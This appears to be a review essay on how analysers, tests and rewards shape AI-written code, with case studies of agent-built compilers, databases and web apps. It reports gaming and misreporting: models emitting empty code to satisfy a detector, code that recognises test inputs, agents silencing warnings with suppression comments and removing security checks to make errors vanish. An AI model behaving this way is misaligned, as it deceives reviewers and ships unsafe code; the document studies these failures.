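An agent can work through an analyser's warnings as it does failing tests. Kadam's review of 628 studies includes 124 on loops that feed the model output from a tool such as an analyser, compiler or profiler. Of these, 94 measured whether the code still worked, and only 12 measured any quality other than the one the loop was meant to improve.

In one of the better-controlled studies, Blyth and colleagues marked warnings from Bandit and the style checker Pylint in code written by GPT-4o, and rejected any revision that failed a test or made the warnings worse. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with a Bandit warning fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%. The AutoSafeCoder system also reduced Bandit warnings, but the share of correct programs fell from 90.9% to 87.8%.

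Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that CodeQL had passed. In another study, adding a static check to a loop raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules didn't detect when the model deleted defensive code. Scanners mostly look for dangerous code that is present. To detect that a permission check has been removed, a scanner would need a rule specifying where one belongs.

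### The same budget without the feedback

Because a loop that calls the model four times has an unfair advantage over a single answer, Kadam compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls (4, 8 or 16). The main baseline, best-of-n sampling, uses the calls to generate independent answers, drops those that fail the examples in the task, and picks the remaining answer with the lowest warning count, weighted by warning type.

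The analyser loop used Pylint, Bandit and Safety, a tool that looks for libraries with known vulnerabilities. It returned up to three warnings per round, security first, and kept a revision only if the code passed the public examples and had fewer warnings. The table shows the results with four calls for two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B:

| Measure | Opus, one answer | Opus, best of four | Opus, analyser loop | Gemma, one answer | Gemma, best of four | Gemma, analyser loop |
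|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Programs with a security warning | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Readability, scored 1 to 5 by a model | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
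| Correct on HumanEval+ | 96.4% | 98.1% | 90.2% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct on recent contest problems | 69.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% |

The loop does much better in the first two rows, but SonarQube produced those counts partly from the reports of the same three tools. CWEval and BaxBench run tests and attacks instead, and on both, the loop was within the margin of error of best-of-n for all four models. Its readability scores were lower than those of best-of-n for all four. The loop is useful to a team that must pass a particular scanner, but the drop in warnings may not bring an equal drop in exploitable code.

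The losses on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, are harder to interpret. Gemma lost 9.94 points compared with a single answer, even though every revision had to pass the public examples. With 16 calls, the loss grew to 13.05 points. Kadam warns that the benchmark is probably contaminated, and a model that has memorised a correct answer can easily break it by revising. A model that already scores 96% also has little room to improve. On contest problems published after the models were trained, the loop made no clear difference to correctness.

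The one loss was on the newer DeepSWE tasks, where Opus solved 75.2% with a single run and 66.2% with the analyser loop, a difference larger than the margin of error. But planning first, self-critique and retrieval also lowered its score by about seven to eight points, so the analyser's warnings may not be the cause.

Kadam, the review's sole author, used language models to screen studies and extract their results, and reviewed these decisions himself. An engineer who checked a sample agreed with the model on 91% of titles and abstracts and 80% of full texts. That engineer and the people who rated the code work for the same company as Kadam. Screening errors could shift the review's counts but not the scores in the table, which come from new runs of the benchmarks.

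### Warnings as part of the reward

Instead of paying for extra calls each time, developers can use an analyser during training, so that the model writes cleaner code at the first attempt. Yao and colleagues' system, REAL, does this with the reward

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests passed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Code that doesn't run gets −1. To see what each part contributes, Yao and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two. These are the results for a model with seven billion parameters on 85 database tasks:

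| Training reward | Passes the tests | No injection found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone made the model much better at passing tests but almost eliminated safe queries. Two smaller models showed the same effect. A query built by pasting user input into the command passes the tests as easily as a parameterised one, so the reward did not discourage unsafe queries. On a broader set of security tasks, the secure share fell much less, from 39.0% to 34.8%.

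The 100% scores call for some caution because the same detector was used to train and grade the model. Kadam trained two Gemma models with a similar reward but also graded them with other measures. The trained models produced fewer programs with security warnings than best-of-n sampling from the untrained models, but the difference on CWEval was within the margin of error.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), a small pilot, shows that a scanner may contribute little. Its reward gave tests a weight of 0.6 and the scanner, Bandit, a weight of 0.4. Because the 1.3-billion-parameter model rarely passed any test, the reward also included partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of 20 problems and passed at least one test on one of them. Bandit found no issues in any program, even before this training, so the security part of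 the reward was the same for all of them.

Their earlier comparison of three larger models helps explain why. StarCoder2 passed all the tests on only 1.3% of problems, but its code had no security warnings on 99.7%, the highest share of the three. DeepSeek-Coder passed on 14.3% and had no warnings on 96.3%. A scanner flags few problems in code that does little or doesn't parse.

### A model in place of the scanner

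Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the scanner with a language model. Their reasons are that scanners cover a fixed list of weaknesses and languages, that they are too slow for the thousands of programs each training step produces, and that many need code that compiles, while training tasks often require only a single function.

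SecCoderX trains an eight-billion-parameter model on known vulnerabilities to explain and then judge whether code has a given weakness. The training tasks also come from known vulnerabilities, so the system can specify which weakness the judge should look for.

Wu and colleagues tested the judge on four sets of labelled code. On average, 59% of its alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 67.9, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4.1. When the judge wasn't told the weakness, it scored 64.0. Two of the four sets come from collections that the judge had also trained on, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on the other two. The judge is therefore about as good as GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025.

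They then used it to train three small coding models. Their main measure counts code only if it both works and is secure. Averaged over two benchmarks, the best model's score rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, while two older training methods lowered it to about 20%. The gains are less certain than this average suggests. One benchmark used another language model to judge whether the code worked. On the other, CWEval, which runs tests, the three models' scores changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points.

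Kadam later compared 66 published techniques, including REAL and SecCoderX, on Gemma 4 31B. Of the 29 that target security, 23 produced code with fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n, but only 6 scored higher on CWEval. The comparison puts the trained models at a disadvantage because most of them used one call per task, while best-of-n used about four.

### Trivial code that satisfies the analyser

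In early experiments with the detector as the only reward, Yao and colleagues' model learned to write empty code or nothing but comments, since such programs have no vulnerabilities. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) had already warned that a model rewarded for avoiding compiler errors could "cheat" by ending the program at once, and used a second model to check that the code looked natural.

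The usual guard against clean code that does nothing is to reward working code as well, but its effect depends on how the two rewards are combined. If REAL weights them equally, such code still scores 0.5, the same as a correct function with an injection flaw. A stricter reward, like the one in Kadam's experiment, gives credit only to code that passes the tests and has no warnings.

SecCoderX does not use tests, because writing them for 24,000 varied tasks would be too expensive. Instead, it compares each program with the one the model would have written before training. The reward adds points for correct format, security and similar length, plus the product of the scores for security, length and structural similarity. By the formula, a secure program with a similar length and 80% structural similarity scores 7.6, an insecure program of similar length scores 2, and an empty program scores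 −3.

Despite that guard, a program of the right length that has nothing in common with the original still scores 6 if the judge considers it secure. Wu and colleagues don't report that their models exploited this, and the trained models' scores on ordinary programming tasks mostly held up. In a separate experiment, removing the check on structure lowered functionality by 5.6 points but slightly raised the combined score.

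Other training methods use further safeguards. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first teaches the model explicit security rules, then rewards usefulness as well as safety. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) counts the Pylint score only for code that parses.

Tests are not a complete guard either, because a model can write code that recognises the test inputs. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to catch this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. During ordinary work, an agent can also silence a warning with a comment, such as `# nosec` for Bandit or `# type: ignore` for Python type checkers. A reviewer should look for these comments, and grading the result with a different tool from the one the agent used also helps.

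### Types and ownership

Scanners are arguably the weakest form of static analysis. A type checker also covers all runs of a program without executing any, and agents already routinely have to satisfy type checkers, because in many languages a program that breaks the type rules doesn't compile.

Rust goes furthest among widely used languages. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. At any moment, a value can have several readers or one writer, but not both. If several threads change the same data, code can access it only through a lock or a similar mechanism. Ordinary Rust code therefore can't use memory after freeing it or contain a data race. If two workers added to the counter `finished` without a lock, the compiler would reject the code, regardless of how a test might have interleaved them.

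These guarantees have limits. If a worker locks the queue once to read the first job and again to remove it, the program still compiles, and two workers can run job 17. A better design prevents this by making sure that taking a job from the queue transfers ownership of it, so only one worker can have it. Rust also permits deadlocks, livelocks and a list of finished jobs that grows forever. Blocks marked `unsafe` and libraries written in C can break the memory rules too.

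Types can also express some security rules. Python's `LiteralString` type is for text made only from strings written in the program. If a database library requires this type for queries, a type checker that supports it will reject `find_jobs` and accept the parameterised version. Breaking the taint rule then produces a type error, which an agent can fix before running anything.

Models can learn to follow static analysis rules. When Yao and colleagues used the Python type checker MyPy as the quality part of their reward, the share of the largest model's programs that passed both MyPy and the tests rose from 10.8% to 62.0%. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised it only to 16.0%.

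### Coverage of the five requirements

Static tools differ widely in how much they can say about the requirements on the job queue:

| Requirement | Coverage by common static tools | What they typically miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each job's code halts | Poor, apart from obvious endless loops. Termination provers do much more. | A converter that follows a circular reference |
| Every submitted job eventually runs | Almost none, apart from patterns such as sleeping with a lock held | Two workers that retry in step forever |
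| No job runs twice | Good for data races in Rust, partial elsewhere | Two locked steps that belong together |
| No user can read another's job | Good for injection, file paths and, in memory-safe languages, memory errors. Poor for access rules. | A missing permission check |
| Memory stays proportional to the queue | Poor, apart from patterns such as files left open. Static cost analysis covers some small programs. | A list that nobody clears |

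Static analysis has an advantage in checking secrecy over tests that check one run at a time. In the earlier example, the wait time shown to Bob depended on the length of Alice's secret document. If a developer marks that length as a source and Bob's page as a sink, taint analysis can trace the flow between them without comparing runs.

But most taint analysers follow only data that the program copies or computes with. If the code sets the wait to 40 seconds when the document has more than 100 pages, and to 10 seconds otherwise, the length affects the wait only through the condition, so the analyser reports nothing. Stricter analysers also track such conditions, but they produce many more false alarms. In both cases, someone first has to declare that the length is secret.

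## Case reports and surveys of deployed code

Researchers chose the tasks in the benchmarks and trials discussed so far. Reports on real projects are less controlled, but they show which faults reach deployed code when nobody has planned a test for them. Tests may have missed a fault because no finite run can show it, because the runs that show it were rare or absent from the tests, or because nothing checked for it.

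### A rewrite of SQLite

Language models have rewritten the database SQLite in 576,000 lines of Rust. The rewrite passed its own tests, but it took 20,171 times as long as SQLite to look up rows by primary key in a table of 100 rows.

SQLite keeps the rows in a tree sorted by this key, so it can find one of 100 rows with about seven comparisons. For these lookups, the rewrite checks every row instead. Over 100 lookups, that makes 10,000 comparisons instead of 700, only 14 times as many, which leaves a factor of about 1,400 unexplained.

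Most of this probably comes from overhead on each lookup, since comparing two numbers takes very little time in any compiled language. SQLite can compile a query once and reuse it. If a database recompiles the query for every lookup, rereads its table definitions and copies each block of data before using it, this work can easily take longer than scanning 100 rows. Timing the lookup on larger tables would separate the two causes, because the overhead stays about the same while the scan grows with the table. At a million rows, a full scan needs about 50,000 times as many comparisons as searching the tree.

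Timing any lookup would have exposed the problem, but the tests did not measure time. A suitable oracle is easy to write because SQLite can serve as the reference. A test could time the same lookup in both programs and fail if the rewrite took more than ten times as long. The difference here is so large that timing noise would hardly affect the result.

### Claude's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic released a C compiler that 16 Claude agents had written in two weeks for just under \$20,000. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback. The agents tested their work against existing compiler test suites and used GCC, a long-established compiler, as an oracle. A script looked for faults in the Linux kernel build by compiling most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the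 resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the script could narrow it down further.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites. Carlini acknowledges that the programs it produces are slower than GCC's even when GCC does no optimisation. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) measures how much slower, by compiling SQLite with both and running 42 database operations. The answers were the same, but the run took 2 hours and 6 minutes instead of 10.3 seconds. A few of the operations show how uneven the slowdown was:

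| Operation | GCC without optimisation | Claude's compiler | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find rows whose value is not in a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129× |
| Join two tables and group the result | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235× |
| Find rows whose value is in a second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777× |
| Group and sort one table | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9× |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7× |

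The first query accounts for about 98% of the two hours. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to the query's billion steps, since SQLite compares each of 100,000 rows with 10,000 others. Each step takes about four times as long because the compiled code keeps moving values between the processor and memory. The program is also too large to fit in the processor's fast cache, which slows it by another factor of two or three.

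These factors multiply to at most 12. If every step takes 12 times as long, the whole program takes 12 times as long, however many steps it runs, so the number of steps can't explain a slowdown of 158,129 times. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, supports the smaller figure. On eight standard benchmark programs, the average performance loss was somewhat above 70%, so the programs took three to four times as long.

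The GCC time is also far too short for a billion steps. Each step would have to take 0.047 nanoseconds, less than one clock cycle of any current processor. SQLite must have done much less work in that build, probably by sorting the 10,000 values into a temporary index once and searching it for each row, which takes about 1.4 million comparisons.

The two builds of the same program seem to have done different amounts of work on the same data. A correct compiler can make each step slower, but it shouldn't change which steps a program takes. The most likely explanation is a compilation error that changed one of SQLite's internal decisions without changing its answers. For example, SQLite might rebuild the temporary index for every row. SQLite (2016) describes a similar bug in the original, human-written code, where a subquery ran inside a loop and the running time grew with the square of the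 table's size.

A change of method can easily produce speed differences this large. CYBERTEC reports a PostgreSQL query that went from 45 minutes to a tenth of a second, about 27,000 times faster. For the compiler, this explanation is still a hypothesis. SQLite can count the steps its internal virtual machine runs, so comparing the counts for the same query in both builds would test it.

If the hypothesis is right, comparing answers missed a correctness bug in the compiler because the bug's only symptom was a longer running time. A time limit on each query would have caught it.

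### Random programs for the compiler

Other errors in the compiler did change the answers. Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs to test compilers. A user reported that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed both tools, then ran YARPGen in a loop, shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix the error. One of the short programs does little more than divide a large unsigned number by 3 and print a value based on the result. Many of the errors came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers.

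After 11 repairs to the compiler, about 200,000 more programs from each tool revealed no errors. By the 3/N rule, the compiler now fails on fewer than about one in 67,000 programs from each tool. But these programs use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more errors in how the compiler handles the rest.

The agents had a good oracle in GCC but lacked inputs that would expose the compiler's faults. Such inputs weren't rare, since about one in seven random Csmith programs was enough. A more ordinary one was the "hello world" example in the project's instructions. Within hours of the release, a user found that it failed on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler didn't look for some standard files in the right place.

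Experts disagree about how closely the compiler fits its tests. Lattner, who built Clang, one of the main C compilers, reviewed the source code and found design choices that seem aimed at passing tests (*The Claude C Compiler*, 2026). He doubted that the compiler would work well beyond those tests. Regehr had thought the design might be too specialised to handle C in general, but found that 11 fairly small repairs were enough for the programs his tools generate. Both could be right if the basic design is sound but the agents stopped refining each part once its tests passed.

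### Crash safety in a PostgreSQL rewrite

The programmer Michael Malis has used agents to produce pgrust, a Rust version of the PostgreSQL database. It passes all 46,066 queries in PostgreSQL's main regression suite. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* finds no sign of tampering with the tests. Its author had Claude compare 18 of the test files with the originals, and they matched byte for byte.

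The tests provide little evidence about whether data survive a crash. A database must have the data safely on disk before it confirms a transaction, so it calls `fsync`, which makes the operating system write the data out and waits for it to finish. The public test script turns `fsync` off, so a database that never called it would get the same score. Turning it off is normal for regression tests, because it makes them faster and doesn't affect the answers to queries.

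To test crash safety, the tester turns `fsync` on, commits many transactions, and records on another machine each one that the database confirms. The tester then cuts the power at a random moment, restarts the database, and checks that it still has every recorded transaction. Killing only the database process isn't enough, because the operating system still holds the data and writes it to disk later. A single missing transaction would show that the requirement isn't met, but a loss may occur only if the power fails within a few milliseconds of a particular write. The tester therefore needs many repetitions, or a simulated disk that discards whatever the database hasn't yet forced it to save.

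It is unknown whether pgrust would pass, but there is some reason for optimism because its code derives from PostgreSQL's. Malis first had agents write a database from scratch, which passed 96% of the regression tests before he abandoned it. For the current version, a tool mechanically translated PostgreSQL's C code, and Claude then rewrote it piece by piece. This process probably preserved much of the crash-recovery logic, including checks that no test covers. The version written from scratch could copy only what was in the tests or the model's memory, so the four-point gap between the two versions' test scores may greatly understate the difference between them.

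The tests could also have missed bugs that depend on how concurrent sessions interleave. PostgreSQL's test program runs about 20 sessions at once, whereas pgrust's public script runs its tests one after another. PostgreSQL has a separate suite for concurrent transactions. pgrust was said to pass that suite at launch, but the script doesn't run it by default. Malis describes pgrust as not ready for production, and nobody is known to have lost data with it.

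A similar translation is already in use. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days with Claude's help. The team, test suite and users stayed the same, and *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* counts 19 regressions, or features that used to work and then broke.

### Vulnerabilities in 200 deployed applications

Case reports can't show how common a fault is, because people tend to write about the striking ones. A survey of a random sample gives a better estimate, at least for the population it samples. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept 9,041 applications in which an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. Of these, 984 were publicly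 accessible web applications, and they picked 200 of them at random.

Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent tried to confirm each one, partly with harmless requests to the live site, and discarded about 40%. Two of the authors then reviewed the remaining 1,287 and accepted 1,186 as exploitable vulnerabilities.

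Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one of these vulnerabilities. Given the sample size, the true share among such applications is probably between 86% and 94%. Deng and colleagues rated two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The most common kind, broken access control, affected 64% of the applications and exposed a large amount of customer information on one healthcare site.

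To find the causes, two authors read the code, its history and its comments, and sorted the vulnerabilities into eight groups:

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't add a protection that the request left out | 658 | Text from another server goes into a web page unchecked |
| The design was meant for a demonstration | 174 | The browser stores login tokens in an encoding that anyone can reverse |
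| A protection reached only part of the code | 110 | New routes require a key, but 11 older ones don't |
| A repair weakened a security control | 100 | A login route with a fixed password gets around a login error |
| A security step was left to the user | 72 | The user publishes database backups together with the code |
| Temporary code stayed in | 50 | Login works without a password check, which a comment promises for later |
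| The code relied on something that doesn't exist | 13 | The program calls a missing encryption function and carries on without encryption |
| The instructions were insecure | 9 | A project guide asks for a simple cipher to hide a secret key |

A single request from the wrong user would reveal most of these flaws, so the developers lacked an oracle, or someone who thought to send that request. In the 100 cases where a repair weakened a control, execution-based feedback may even have contributed. The agent saw an error, removed the check that caused it, and then saw the program work. In the example with the missing encryption function, the run produced an error, but the program's error handling hid it.

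These causes are less certain than the vulnerabilities. A bad instruction leaves a trace only if somebody saved it in the project, so some of the 658 cases in the largest group may have started with something the user typed. The study also doesn't report what tests the applications had passed, so it shows which flaws reach working websites, but not how many had passed a serious test suite.

The auditors may have missed some vulnerabilities, but two outside researchers who examined 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier reports found nothing new. On an application with a known list of flaws, the method found 95.7% of them. The sample also covers only open-source projects that agents wrote almost alone, so the 91% is weak evidence about companies where engineers review what agents write.

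### Replaying the same requests

Deng and colleagues also tested what reduces these flaws. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each case three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, received a short request in plain language.

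| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

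Asking the agent to check its own work barely helped, while adding a phrase about production more than halved the rate. Detailed technical requests produced the worst results. The records suggest that agents followed these requests more literally and relied less on their own judgement about security.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, the three identical attempts did not all have the same outcome, so a single secure result is weak evidence that an agent will handle the same request securely next time.

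The 25.7% comes from 70 requests that had all produced a vulnerability before, which makes them harder than average, and a different model handled them this time. It is therefore not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code.

### Loops without a limit in agent software

Another survey looks for failures to stop. It concerns software that runs agents, whoever wrote it. This is a simplified version of a loop from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA:

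```python
while True:
    result = model.invoke(messages)
    if result.text or result.tool_calls:
        return result
    messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
```

If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a reminder to the conversation and tries again. If the model keeps returning empty answers, the loop continues, and each round costs money and makes the conversation longer. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite agentic loop in *When Agents Do Not Stop*.

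Tests with a working model pass because the loop returns on the first attempt. No finite run can show that the loop never ends, but a developer can set a limit, such as five attempts. A test can then replace the model with a stand-in that always returns an empty answer and check that the program stops after the fifth attempt.

IAL-Scan uses static analysis to find such loops in existing code. It first builds a graph of which parts of a program can run after which others. An ordinary analyser would miss many of these connections because agent frameworks create them through configuration. IAL-Scan then looks for cycles that contain a model call, a tool call or growing data, and checks whether some limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner loop isn't enough if an outer loop can restart it.

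Hou and colleagues ran it on 6,549 Python projects that use one of eight such frameworks. The analysis found 340 suspicious cycles, a language model reduced these to 74, and two authors confirmed 68 of the 74 by reading the code, a precision of 91.9%. The confirmed loops are in 47 projects, 0.7% of those searched. In the six false alarms, a limit did exist but was hard to see, for example because it was a framework default.

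A "confirmed" case is one where the authors found no effective limit in the code. The loop may never have run indefinitely in practice, since that would also take a model or tool that keeps failing in a way that continues the loop. The 0.7% is a minimum, because the authors found seven more cases among the reports of two simpler methods, and there are probably others that no method reported. The filtering step also varied between runs. In two repeat runs, the language model kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 real cases.

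Codex, a general coding agent, found 50 of the 68 and raised 140 alarms in total. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the only projects included were the 264 in which IAL-Scan had already found a suspicious cycle, and Codex had three minutes for each. An agent that reviews its own project without that time limit might well do better.

### Comparisons with human-written code

None of these reports shows that agents write worse code than people. Showing that would require auditing human-written applications of similar size and purpose in the same way. Deng and colleagues report broken access control in 64% of the applications in their survey, alongside a figure of 3.74% from OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security. But the two figures come from different kinds of applications and different detection methods, and Deng and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

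Compilers allow a somewhat closer comparison, because Regehr's group has used the same tools on human-written ones for years. It found many hundreds of bugs in them, mostly in complicated optimization code. The errors in Claude's compiler were more basic, like those of a programmer who hasn't read the C standard closely. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found one like that in GCC, and recalls perhaps one or two in Clang, from its early days. The comparison is uneven, however, because GCC has had decades of testing and repair and Claude's compiler was two weeks old.

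None of the cases here includes a post-mortem, which would provide more information about the causes of failures in use, and none involves a deadlock or memory leak in a running service. The closest is CVE-2025-48757, a 2025 public vulnerability record that Deng and colleagues cite. Databases behind Lovable-generated sites lacked adequate access rules, so attackers could read users' data without logging in. A post-mortem would also have to establish who wrote the faulty code, which tests it had passed and why those tests missed the fault.

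Such faults can go unnoticed in mature human-written software for years. In 2018, PostgreSQL's developers learned that for twenty years they had misunderstood how Linux reports a failed `fsync`. Antithesis, a software testing company, describes a data race that had existed in SQLite since 2010 and that SQLite's developers fixed only in 2026. The developers never reproduced it in normal operation, so they had to add code to SQLite that forces the bad timing before they could test the fix.
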